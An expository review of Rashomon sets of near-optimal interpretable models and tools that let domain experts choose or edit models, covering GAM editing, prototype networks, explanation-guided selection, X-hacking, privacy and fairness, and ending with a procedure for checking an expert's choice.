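Experts can state some of their knowledge only after seeing a model that violates it, so an analyst cannot build that knowledge into training. For example, a doctor listing rules for a pneumonia model would probably not think to say that the risk of death should not drop at the age of 100, but would object at once to a model in which it does. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, describe the cycle that usually follows. The expert objects, the analyst changes the training program and produces another model, and the expert finds a new fault.

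Rudin and colleagues call this the interaction bottleneck. In their experience, users are rarely satisfied with the first interpretable model they see, because its flaws are easy to spot, and each objection then means a new optimisation problem. They propose computing the whole Rashomon set once, before consulting the expert. A new demand then requires only a search through existing models, all of them near-optimal. Finding the whole set takes much more computing than finding one model, but they report that it takes minutes for most reasonably sized problems with small trees, additive models or scoring systems. (Heile and colleagues have since made the search for trees much faster.)

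An expert would struggle to inspect thousands of models one by one. At 30 seconds each, 1,365 decision trees would take more than 11 hours. Rudin and colleagues argue that people can easily explore even hundreds of millions of models if a program organises them well, but their perspective article does not test this claim on users. Looking at 100 million models for one second each would take over three years, so an expert has to be able to rule out most of them without looking at them.

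Showing experts the models first also removes the safeguard of recording their expectations in advance, so the analyst should at least write down each objection and its reason before checking how a correction affects accuracy.

### Browsing decision trees

*TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that groups decision trees by their rules. A rule is one path through a tree, such as "no juvenile crimes and more than three prior crimes, so likely to reoffend". For the COMPAS reoffending data, 1,365 trees within 5% of the best contain 5,384 rules.

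TimberTrek draws the routes as a set of rings. The segments of the inner ring stand for the first condition in a route, those of the next ring for the second, and so on. The width of a segment shows how many trees lie beyond it, and its colour shows the feature. Clicking a segment hides every tree that does not share that beginning. At the end of a route, the user can open the full tree and place several trees side by side. The user can also filter the trees by accuracy, depth, features used and the smallest number of cases in any leaf.

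In the paper's main example, a fictional data scientist wants a tree that uses neither age nor sex. More than half of the trees start with prior crimes, and a filter shows that every tree uses this feature. Filtering out the trees that use age or sex leaves 33, few enough to read in about 15 minutes.

The width of a segment is a poor measure of a feature's importance. The analyst has to turn the number of prior crimes into several yes-or-no questions, which can produce many nearly identical trees, while sex needs only one question. The filter is better evidence of importance because it shows that every tree in the set uses prior crimes.

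Wang and colleagues did not test TimberTrek with any experts or other users. Their second example, about car insurance, is also hypothetical. The program handles only yes-or-no outcomes and becomes hard to read with many features or deep trees.

### How a request becomes a small optimisation problem

A program can list small trees, but the set of good generalized additive models (GAMs) is infinite because their curves can shift by any amount, so Zhong and colleagues describe the set with a formula. They divide each feature into ranges, such as blood pressure from 60 to 70, and give each range one height, which makes every curve a series of steps. To predict a yes-or-no outcome, the model adds the heights that apply to a patient and converts the total into a probability.

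The whole model is then a list of heights, $\omega$. When the ranges are fixed, the loss is a smooth bowl with its lowest point at some $\omega^*$. Near that point,

$$L(\omega)\approx L(\omega^*)+\tfrac12(\omega-\omega^*)^{T}H(\omega-\omega^*)$$

where the matrix $H$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards in each direction. There is no term for the slope, because the slope is zero at the bottom of the bowl. If $\theta$ is the highest loss allowed, the near-optimal models are approximately those with

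$$(\omega-\omega^*)^{T}Q\,(\omega-\omega^*)\le 1,\qquad Q=\frac{H}{2\,(\theta-L(\omega^*))}.$$

This is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions where a change quickly reduces accuracy and long in directions where the data contain little information. Other things being equal, a step that applies to a hundredth as many patients can move about ten times as far.

In a model of deaths in intensive care, the curve for a measure of lung function had a deep dip over a range that contained only about three of the 24,508 patients. Zhong and colleagues drew 10,000 models from the ellipsoid. The curve dipped at that point in 7,012 of them but jumped upwards in some of the others. A doctor who saw only the first model might try to explain a dip that the data hardly support.

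The true set is only approximately an ellipsoid, so the program adjusts the centre $\omega_c$ and the matrix $Q$ to make the ellipsoid as large as possible while keeping almost all its models within the loss limit. This took between 12 seconds and about seven minutes on four datasets. Merging neighbouring ranges forces their heights to be equal, which restricts the models to a flat slice through the ellipsoid. The slice is itself an ellipsoid, so the program can describe a simpler set of staircases in under a thousandth of a second, instead of the several minutes a fresh calculation takes.

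Suppose an expert now asks for one curve to rise throughout. If its heights are $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_B$, the program solves

$$\min_{\omega}\ (\omega-\omega_c)^{T}Q\,(\omega-\omega_c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \omega_1\le\omega_2\le\dots\le\omega_B .$$

If the minimum is at most 1, the solution is a model in the ellipsoid that meets the request; otherwise, no such model exists. The problem is convex because the quantity to minimise is bowl-shaped and any weighted average of two rising curves also rises, so a standard solver cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not the global one.

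For example, take a curve with two steps, where the second should be higher but the best model puts them at 0.5 and 0.3. Let the ellipsoid be

$$90\,(\omega_1-0.5)^2+10\,(\omega_2-0.3)^2\le 1,$$

with a larger number for the first step because more patients fall there. The cheapest way to stop the curve falling is to set both heights to 0.48, which gives 0.36, so a near-optimal model meets the request. If the second number were also 90, the best common height would be 0.4 and the result 1.8. The data would then contradict the expert too strongly for any model in the ellipsoid to comply.

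An expert can also draw a new curve. The program then finds the model in the ellipsoid with the smallest squared distance from the drawing:

$$\min_{\omega}\ \lVert\omega-\omega_{\text{req}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad(\omega-\omega_c)^{T}Q\,(\omega-\omega_c)\le 1 .$$

Zhong and colleagues tried both kinds of request on a diabetes dataset of 768 women, where the curve for blood pressure jumped at about 60. Making the curve fall throughout took 0.04 seconds. They also drew two curves that removed the jump in different ways. Neither was in the ellipsoid, so the program found the nearest model that was, taking about 0.002 seconds each time. Both of these models still had a small jump. The nearest model may also lose a property of the drawing. When they drew a rising curve for body mass index, the program did not require the closest match to rise throughout, so an expert who cares about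 direction should ask for it explicitly.

The researchers also measured the accuracy of models drawn at random from the ellipsoid on test data:

| Dataset | Best model | Average at 1% tolerance | Average at 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 69.6% | 68.3% | 64.9% |
| FICO (loan default) | 72.0% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| Diabetes | 76.0% | 76.0% | 75.5% |
| Intensive care | 88.6% | 88.6% | 88.4% |

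The researchers say that all the models in the set predict equally well on new data. This is nearly true at a tolerance of 1%, though on COMPAS the average model loses 1.3 percentage points, and almost five at a tolerance of 10%. The tolerance applies to the training loss, including penalties on complicated curves, so the analyst still has to test the model that an expert chooses. The researchers invented all the requests, and no experts took part.

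### Editing the curves by hand

*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) lets the expert edit the curves directly. The user selects part of a curve on the screen and drags it, flattens it, draws a straight line across it, or makes it rise or fall throughout. The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical doctor editing a pneumonia model. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) reported making the same edits with a real doctor.

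The model uses 46 features and the records of 14,199 patients to estimate the risk of dying from pneumonia. On its age curve, the predicted likelihood of death jumped by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might give too little care to patients just under 87. The team replaced the curve between 81 and 87 with a straight line, so the predicted risk rises gradually.

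They made two other changes. Past the age of 100, the predicted risk fell to that of people about 30 years younger, perhaps because there were so few patients of that age. The team raised it to the level of patients slightly younger than 100. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for others, probably because they had received earlier and more intensive care. The team removed the effect of asthma, which they considered a cautious edit, since asthma might actually raise the risk.

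One physician and three researchers took part in this session. A machine-learning researcher made the edits after the group discussed them on a video call. In a second session, another physician edited a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis. Both physicians belonged to the research team, so neither was an independent judge of the tool.

In the sepsis session, choosing an editing tool required medical knowledge. The predicted risk fluctuated as breathing became faster than normal, although it should only rise. A straight line would have removed the fluctuations, but also a level stretch that the physician wanted to keep because moderately fast breathing is common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis. The physician therefore used the tool that makes a curve rise with the smallest possible changes. The physician also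 raised the predicted risk at very low blood pressure, even though many of those readings were probably errors, judging that missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm.

#### Edits that leave the Rashomon set

A model chosen from the Rashomon set is guaranteed to have a loss within the tolerance, but an edited model may not, because GAM Changer alters one curve and leaves the others as they were. In the earlier two-feature example, a doctor might object to the negative weight in $1.7x_1-0.7x_2$ and delete it, which leaves $1.7x_1$ and raises the error from 1.049 to 1.49. Searching the set for a model without negative weights would also adjust the weight on $x_1$, and could return the model $x_1$, with an error of 1.

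Zhong and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. After each edit, the program can put the new heights into the formula for the ellipsoid. If the result is above 1, the edited model is outside the ellipsoid, and the program can offer the nearest model inside it.

An expert may still have good reason to choose a model outside the set. Patients with asthma probably did die less often in the hospitals that supplied the data, so removing the effect could make the model less accurate on those records. But the lower risk may have depended on the extra care, which a hospital might withhold if it trusted the model. Accuracy on the old records does not measure how well the model would perform once doctors act on its predictions.

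GAM Changer recalculates accuracy, AUC and the number of each kind of error after every edit. The user can see these figures for all patients, for those in the selected part of the curve, or for a group such as women. Edits that affect few patients barely change the overall figures. Raising the predicted risk for the oldest patients lowered accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients in 5,000, but those two were 7% of the 28 patients the edit affected. The program also shows that the 28 were disproportionately women.

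In both medical sessions, the 5,000 cases on screen came from the training data, so the display could show when an edit did damage but could not measure accuracy on new patients. Loading held-out cases would be better, although a user who keeps adjusting the model to improve the figures will gradually fit it to those cases too. GAM Changer records every edit with a comment, so a colleague can later check or undo it.

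#### Data scientists who edited the same model

Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists to try the program on a model of loan repayment. Four worked in finance, two in healthcare and one in the media, and all had built GAMs before. On a seven-point scale, they rated the program an average of 6.14 for ease of use and 7 for enjoyment. The study did not test whether their edits improved the model.

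They disagreed about one curve. The model gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than applicants with slightly more. Five of the seven thought this made sense, since people without debts may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised the score anyway. One argued that other features already covered inexperience, and the other did not want to punish people for having no debt. A third kept the overall trend but smoothed out small bumps in the curve, believing they came from overfitting. A fourth would not raise the score without asking finance experts. The edited model therefore depends partly on who edits it, even when people agree about why a pattern exists.

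### Replacing an image model that uses a misleading cue

Some image networks use parts that a person can inspect, though they have no simple curves to edit. *Many Near-Optimal Interpretable Models for High-Stakes Machine Learning Deployment and Discovery*, Donnelly's 2026 dissertation at Duke University, reports that a large set of near-optimal networks of this kind lets users correct misleading reasoning while maintaining predictive performance. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called Proto-RSet, and its tests.

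These networks compare parts of a new image with learned examples called prototypes. A network might classify a picture as an auklet because part of it resembles part of a known auklet. The last layer gives each prototype a weight and adds up the weighted similarities. If a prototype shows the background instead of the bird, a person can see the mistake.

Proto-RSet keeps the image-processing layers and the prototypes fixed and varies only the final weights. This leaves a logistic regression, so the near-optimal weights form approximately the same kind of ellipsoid as for GAMs. Each prototype can count only in favour of its own class, which makes the matrix describing the ellipsoid 40,000 times smaller for 200 classes. To remove a prototype, the program finds the slice of the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. The other weights change to compensate, and in one example another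 prototype's weight roughly doubled. If the slice is empty, every model in the ellipsoid uses the prototype.

For the main test, the researchers took photographs of 200 bird species and added a coloured square to the training images of 100 of them, with a different colour for each species. The trained network used the squares to recognise some birds. The researchers then asked 31 people recruited online to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. On average, each person removed 81 prototypes in 34 minutes. The researchers also removed the same prototypes by other methods:

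| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | Almost none | −6.4 |
| Penalise the weights and retrain the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug, which retrains the network | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 |

ProtoPDebug's result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points. Retraining only the last layer reduced accuracy about as little as Proto-RSet did, but it did not guarantee that the removed prototypes would lose all their influence. Proto-RSet's main advantages over retraining the last layer are therefore its speed and that guarantee. The 31 participants did not need to know anything about birds, because the instructions told them what to look for. The test shows that people can quickly remove a flaw they recognise, but it does not show whether specialists would recognise subtler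 ones.

A second test used 11,720 images of skin lesions. Donnelly and colleagues judged that 10 of a network's 21 prototypes either responded to parts of the image outside the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program warned that no model in the ellipsoid omitted the tenth. When they removed it anyway and then repeated the other removals, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They chose which prototypes to remove without consulting dermatologists.

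The warning applies only to models with the same image-processing layers and prototypes, and another network might not need the cue. The program can add prototypes chosen at random from the training images and search again. If that fails too, a dermatologist who objects to the tenth prototype would need a different network or different data, as with the classifier that relied on surgical ink.

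## Checking whether the better-matching model is a better model

The search picks the model that agrees most with the expert, so high agreement is not evidence that this model is better than the others in the Rashomon set. Testing whether it is better requires evidence that the search did not use, such as the model's accuracy on new patients, in another hospital or in a later year.

### Why agreement might indicate quality, and why it might not

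Experts know things that aren't in the data. Jia, Frank and colleagues, in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, describe two small decision trees that are equally accurate on a handful of cases but use different features. If an expert knows which features cause the outcome, the tree that uses them is more likely to be accurate on future cases.

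This argument fails if the expert is wrong, and the earlier two-feature example shows roughly how reliable an expert has to be. Suppose an analyst must choose the weight $t$ on $x_2$ for a second hospital, where the two features are uncorrelated and the error is $1+2t^2$. An expert who knows that $x_2$ has no effect chooses $t=0$, which gives an error of 1, while one who wrongly believes that it matters chooses $t=0.7$, which raises the error to 1.98.

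An analyst who ignores both experts and fits the model to 100 cases from the first hospital gets an average error of about 1.20 at the second. An expert therefore has to be right about 80% of the time to do better than this fitted model. With 10,000 cases, the fitted model's average error is 1.002, and the expert would have to be right 99.8% of the time.

The example favours relying on the data, because the most accurate model at the first hospital is also the right one for the second. This does not hold for the skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink. More photographs from the same clinics would only have strengthened its dependence on the ink, so a dermatologist's objection is useful however large the sample.

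A second objection is that a model chosen for agreeing with an expert cannot be evidence for that expert's opinion. Each expert in the example can find a model within 5% of the best that agrees with them, so finding one does not show which expert is right. Choosing for agreement can also hide useful information. The pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk was dangerous as a guide to admission, but it suggested that treating them early was likely to help.

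### Results on new data

Jia and colleagues tested whether explanations help to choose a model. They used 534 photographs, some of which show kahikatea, a conifer found only in New Zealand. Experts had marked the pixels that belong to the trees. The researchers trained each of seven image networks on 20% of the photographs and saved a copy after each of 50 rounds of training. They scored every copy on another 10% by

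$$\alpha\times\text{accuracy}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{explanation quality}$$

and tested the top-scoring copy on the remaining 70%. Explanation quality is the chance that a marked pixel has a higher attribution than an unmarked one. They repeated the procedure on ten random divisions of the photographs. The middle column below uses $\alpha=0.8$, which gave the highest average over the seven networks.

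| Network | Accuracy only | Mostly accuracy ($\alpha=0.8$) | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.2% | 82.1% | 80.0% |
| DenseNet | 82.4% | 83.2% | 81.4% |
| Inception-V3 | 82.2% | 82.5% | 76.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 82.7% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 83.4% | 83.5% | 82.6% |
| SqueezeNet | 82.0% | 81.5% | 77.3% |
| VGG-11 | 84.4% | 84.5% | 83.7% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that consulting explanations improves the choice for every network except SqueezeNet. The average gain at $\alpha=0.8$ is 0.27 percentage points, or about one of the 374 test photographs. This figure slightly overstates the gain, because picking the best $\alpha$ requires looking at the test results. Choosing by explanation alone lowered accuracy for six of the seven networks.

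In another test, the researchers chose AlexNet copies by explanation alone. Test accuracy was 82.3% when they used expert markings for only a tenth of the validation photographs, and 79.9% when they used markings for all of them. More expert markings should not make the choice worse, so differences of two points can probably arise by chance.

The same study reports that more accurate networks have better explanations, based on eight correlations between 0.52 and 0.79 on the tree photographs and a set of bird photographs. With seven networks, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only one did. All the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the study cannot show whether networks that agree more with experts do better at a new site.

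Studies of language models have found no reliable link between matching human explanations and performing better. Prasad and colleagues also tested their eight models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shallow shortcuts. The models that did better on HANS did not necessarily match human explanations better. HANS is closer to a test on new data, but the researchers measured agreement only on examples the models had got wrong, where matching a human explanation is less obviously a virtue.

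Havaldar and colleagues found weak correlations between expert alignment and accuracy, but they may have tested too few language models to reliably detect a moderate link. If each correlation is based on six models, it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

Two image studies show larger gains on new kinds of data, but neither involved experts. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) trains a classifier together with a second component that learns which image regions matter, and pushes the classifier's attributions towards those regions. A model trained this way on one photograph collection was 96.6% accurate on another, compared with 91.9% for the best rival method. *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (2023) trains models to give stable explanations when the data change. This raised accuracy from 46.1% to 53.0% on photographs of wild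 animals from unfamiliar locations. Controlling what a model relies on can therefore help it on new data even when nobody checks whether it agrees with experts.

The clearest evidence for agreement comes from cases where people expect a particular cue to mislead a model. In the experiment with coloured squares on handwritten digits, the model whose attributions fell on the digit stayed accurate when the colours became random, while the other did not. The researchers had planted the cue and then removed it, so they knew the expectation was correct and that the test would reveal it. General agreement scores have done less well. In the VisFIS tests, for example, they did not help to predict accuracy on a different mix of questions. If an expert can name a cue that will fail elsewhere, that is a good reason to prefer a model that does not rely on it, and a much stronger reason than a somewhat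 higher correlation with the expert's ranking of features.

### X-hacking

An analyst can also search for agreement to mislead. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) named this practice after p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports only the statistically significant ones. A drug company, for instance, might look for an accurate model in which its drug appears unrelated to side effects. Each step of the analysis would be defensible on its own, but the company would not mention the other models.

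Let $S$ be the models that a search has tried, $b$ the accuracy of an ordinary baseline model, and $x^*$ the feature that matters most in the baseline. If the analyst wants $x^*$ to look unimportant, the two relevant groups are

$$R=\{m\in S:\ \text{accuracy}(m)\ge b\},\qquad C=\{m\in S:\ \text{rank}_m(x^*)>k\}.$$

$R$ contains the models that are accurate enough to defend, and $C$ contains those in which $x^*$ is not among the top $k$ features. Any model in their overlap, the confirmatory Rashomon set $R\cap C$, is suitable.

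The simplest method is cherry-picking. Sharma and colleagues ran an AutoML program, which automatically tries many combinations of data preparation, model and settings, for an hour on each of 23 datasets, optimizing only for accuracy. They then looked for models that were more accurate than a random forest with default settings and did not have the forest's top feature, measured by SHAP, among their own top three. They found none for about a third of the datasets. For a similar share, almost every model that was more accurate also met the second condition.

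In that last group the baseline was the unusual model, so an analyst who reported the new ranking would be describing what most good models show. Deception is easier to recognise when good models disagree. On heart disease data, for example, several models more accurate than the baseline reversed the apparent effect of height. An analyst could present one of them as evidence that tall people are at lower risk and leave out the good models that showed the opposite effect or none.

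The second method, directed search, tries to raise accuracy and lower the importance of the chosen feature at the same time. It found a confirming model within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets. Fourteen of those searches took less than six minutes, and the quickest took three seconds. Searches of 12 hours each covered the four most important features of every dataset, 92 features in all. For most features, a search that learned from its earlier attempts was about three times as fast as a random one.

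For 20 of the 92 features, neither search found a defensible model, which Sharma and colleagues take as a sign that these features resist X-hacking. But they define "defensible" by accuracy, so some of these searches may have failed because they found no model as accurate as the baseline. The baseline is a default random forest, which may be much less accurate than the best model available. A limit close to the best loss would probably leave fewer confirming models in the searches that succeeded.

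X-hacking is easiest when features carry overlapping information, because a model can shift its reliance from one to another. Sharma and colleagues say it is impossible without a change in accuracy if all the features are independent. Even if the features in the two-feature example were uncorrelated, a 5% tolerance would still allow any $t$ between about −0.16 and 0.16, so an analyst could claim a small effect in either direction. Their study shows what is possible but presents no cases of X-hacking in published work.

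### How an honest search differs

The cherry-picker solves the problem

$$\max_m I(m)\ \text{ subject to }\ \text{accuracy}(m)\ge b,$$

where $I$ measures support for the desired conclusion. This has the same form as the search for an expert-aligned model, with $I$ in place of the agreement score. A program such as EXAGREE would therefore work just as well with a lobbyist's ranking as with a doctor's, and the difference has to come from how people use it.

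The first safeguard is to fix the expert's expectation in advance, so that an analyst can't look at what the data allow and then find an expert who expects it. This is not enough on its own, since a lobbyist also knows the desired conclusion beforehand. The record should therefore include who stated the expectation, when, and why, so that others can judge the reason. Sharma and colleagues suggest registering the whole analysis plan in advance, though it would have to cover the full range of models and settings that the software may try.

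The second safeguard is to disclose how many models the analyst examined, what the tolerance was and what the search maximised. The third is to report the range across the set. In the two-feature example, an analyst who chooses the model $0.7x_1+0.3x_2$ should add that the weight on $x_2$ ranges from −0.71 to 0.71 among models within 5% of the best. A reader can then see that the chosen weight reflects the expert's preference and that the data would allow the opposite sign.

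A reviewer who has the data can check the range independently. Sharma and colleagues propose running a separate AutoML search and drawing a histogram of the explanation across all the good models. A reported value far out in the tail is consistent with X-hacking, but a search done in good faith can also return one, because the model that best matches the experts may be unusual. The histogram therefore shows whether the explanation is typical, but not whether the analyst meant to mislead.

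#### What disclosure reveals about the training data

Publishing the models themselves has a cost. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, which appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, find that each additional near-optimal model gives an attacker another view of the training data. For a single decision tree with $l$ leaves and $d$ yes-or-no features, they prove that the information it contains about the data grows no faster than

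$$l\log d .$$

With 20 yes-or-no features, for example, there are about 72 million different five-leaf trees, so seeing one reveals at most about 26 bits, the equivalent of 26 yes-or-no answers. Records of 1,000 people with these features can hold 20,000 bits, so one small tree reveals little of the data. Ten trees could reveal up to ten times as much.

Hsu and colleagues compared collections of trees that differed in size and variety on the COMPAS reoffending data. As variety increased, an attacker could reconstruct the training data more accurately. But when someone found inputs that fooled one model, more variety also helped its owner switch to an equally accurate model that did not make the same mistake.

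An analyst can keep most of the safeguard with less risk of revealing the training data by publishing the range of each feature's effect across the models and showing the models only to an auditor who has agreed to keep them confidential. A summary calculated from the models cannot contain more information about the training data than the models do.

### Who may choose

When near-optimal models make different predictions for the same person, choosing between them also decides how that person is treated. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, consider an applicant whose loan a bank refuses although an equally accurate model would have approved it. The bank cannot justify the refusal by its model's accuracy, because the other model is just as accurate. They accept that accuracy entitles no one to a particular prediction, but argue that the bank still needs a reason for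 its choice of model.

One recommendation is to write a "meta-rule" that lists the properties a model must have and justifies each one. An example rule requires over 95% accuracy, features taken only from recent banking activity, and similar true positive rates across demographic groups. The developer should also record the limits of money, staff and data that restricted the search. Agreement with experts could be one item in such a rule, provided the rule also gives the reason for each expectation.

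Several models may still satisfy the rule. Black and colleagues describe three ways to proceed. Suppose that 70% of the remaining models would approve an applicant:

- **Majority vote:** the applicant gets the loan. This suits a government agency, which has to be consistent.
- **Random prediction:** the applicant has a 70% chance of approval. This suits frequent decisions with low stakes, such as which advertisement to show.
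- **Random model:** the lender draws one model and uses it for everybody. This suits markets with many lenders, because if all of them used the majority vote, the same people would be refused everywhere.

A majority vote preserves some expectations. If no model switches from "high risk" to "low risk" as creatinine rises, neither does the vote. But an expert who could read one small tree may be unable to follow a vote among hundreds.

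A credit analyst may know what predicts default, but that does not settle how a lender should spread its mistakes among applicants. Approving a model's reasons is also different from approving its results. Black and colleagues cite two credit models that made identical predictions for every case, although one model's explanation pointed to gender and the other's to income and tax payments. They also read American lending rules, as of 2022, to mean that a lender could be liable for failing to adopt the least discriminatory of several equally accurate models, even if its experts preferred another.

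In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 358 American adults, asking each about one of eight uses of a model, from detecting tumours to upgrading airline seats. Participants rated the model's fairness, learned that a second model was equally good but sometimes disagreed with it, and rated the first model again. Their overall ratings did not change significantly, but they became slightly less confident that the outcomes would be fair and slightly more willing to accept the model's use.

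They had much stronger views on what to do when the models disagreed. When one of the two options offered was to let a human expert decide, they chose it 79.5% of the time, and even more often when the stakes were high. They chose a random decision only 27.9% of the time it was offered, although philosophers have defended lotteries as fair. They also disliked the usual practice of keeping the original model and ignoring the disagreement.

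This supports letting experts judge disputed cases, but it doesn't directly support letting them choose the model, because the survey did not offer that option. Judging every disputed case may also be impractical. Meyer and colleagues cite estimates for COMPAS in which equally good linear models conflict on 44% of people, and equally good decision trees on 69%. They suggest first reducing the disagreement, for example by combining models, and sending only the remaining disputed cases to a person.

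### What makes an expert trust a model

Letting experts decide is less of a safeguard if they approve any explanation that looks right. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* with 22 doctors and 22 computer science students, who judged image models on three tasks: telling male from female monarch butterflies, telling monarchs from a similar species, and telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. The researchers taught only the students to recognise the sexes, taught both groups to recognise the species, and taught neither group about X-rays, so that they could compare people with and without the relevant knowledge on different subjects.

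For each task, participants saw four explanations. Each showed a highlighted part of the image and a faithfulness score from 0 to 1, indicating how accurately the explanation described the model. The highlighted part was either relevant or irrelevant to the task, and the score was either very high or very low. Participants had been told that every model was 97% accurate, and they then rated the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

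| Change in average rating on X-rays | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant instead of irrelevant region, high faithfulness | +1.81 | +0.23 |
| Relevant instead of irrelevant region, low faithfulness | +1.11 | 0 |
| High instead of low faithfulness, relevant region | +0.82 | +0.32 |
| High instead of low faithfulness, irrelevant region | +0.11 | +0.09 |

For people who knew the subject, the region made a statistically significant difference in all eight comparisons across the three tasks, while faithfulness made no significant difference in any of them. (The paper states a significance threshold of 0.0001, but its formula, 0.05 divided by 36 tests, gives 0.0014, which is the threshold its results follow.) Doctors and students who had just learned to tell the butterfly species apart behaved like the doctors looking at X-rays, so a short lesson was enough to produce the effect.

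Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness. The evidence for this is much weaker, since the difference was significant in only one of four comparisons. The students looking at X-rays hardly responded to either property.

The second row of the table matters most for choosing a model. Doctors rated a model more than a point higher when the highlighted region was relevant, even though the faithfulness score indicated that the explanation did not describe the model. The researchers drew these explanations by hand for imaginary models, and the doctors were new to the faithfulness score, so the effect may be smaller with real tools and more training. The result is still a good reason to test an explanation's faithfulness before showing it to an expert, who cannot be expected to discount a picture that looks correct.

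### A checking procedure

The following steps test whether an expert's choice is better than other models of similar accuracy. Before the search, the analyst fixes the tolerance and the agreement score, writes down the expert's expectations, and sets some of these aside. After the search, the analyst keeps the chosen model, the most accurate model and 20 others drawn at random from the Rashomon set. Without the random models, the analyst could not tell whether a good result came from the expert's knowledge or from the model belonging to the set.

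1. **Fresh test data.** Measure all the models on cases that played no part in training, in the search or in setting the tolerance. This shows whether the chosen model is still near-optimal. If it is not, its earlier score was partly luck, and the analyst needs new cases to test a replacement.

2. **Another site or period.** Measure the same models on data from a different hospital, region or year. This is the main test, because models with equal accuracy at home can behave very differently elsewhere, as D'Amour and colleagues found. If agreement had no bearing on accuracy at the new site, the chosen model would have only one chance in 21 of beating all 20 random ones. The most accurate model provides a second comparison, since it is what the analyst would have used without an expert. Hsu and colleagues show that a Rashomon set remains valid under small changes in the data, so a modest shift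 does not require a new set. After a large shift, some members may no longer be near-optimal, and the results will show which.

3. **Expectations withheld from the search.** Check how many of the expectations set aside the chosen model meets, and compare this with the random models. If a typical model meets half of them, a model chosen by luck would meet all four of four expectations about 6% of the time, so it is better to set aside more than four. They also have to be reasonably independent of the ones used in the search. A model that had to respond correctly to one measure of cancer stage will probably do so for another.

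4. **A second expert.** Ask somebody who did not write the expectations, preferably from another institution, to state their own before seeing any model. Then show them the chosen model and several of the random ones, unlabelled and in random order. Partial dependence plots are suitable for expectations about direction. For attributions, first scramble the features that the explanation calls important and confirm that the predictions change. If the second expert prefers a different model, report both choices together with their results at the new site.

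Teney and colleagues found that the best classifier for one group of new hospitals was usually not the best for another, so a hospital that adopts the chosen model should repeat the second step with its own patients. A few hundred labelled cases may be enough to detect a large failure. If exactly one of two models is correct on 15% of cases, the difference in their accuracy measured on 400 cases has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a gap of four points or more would be noticeable.
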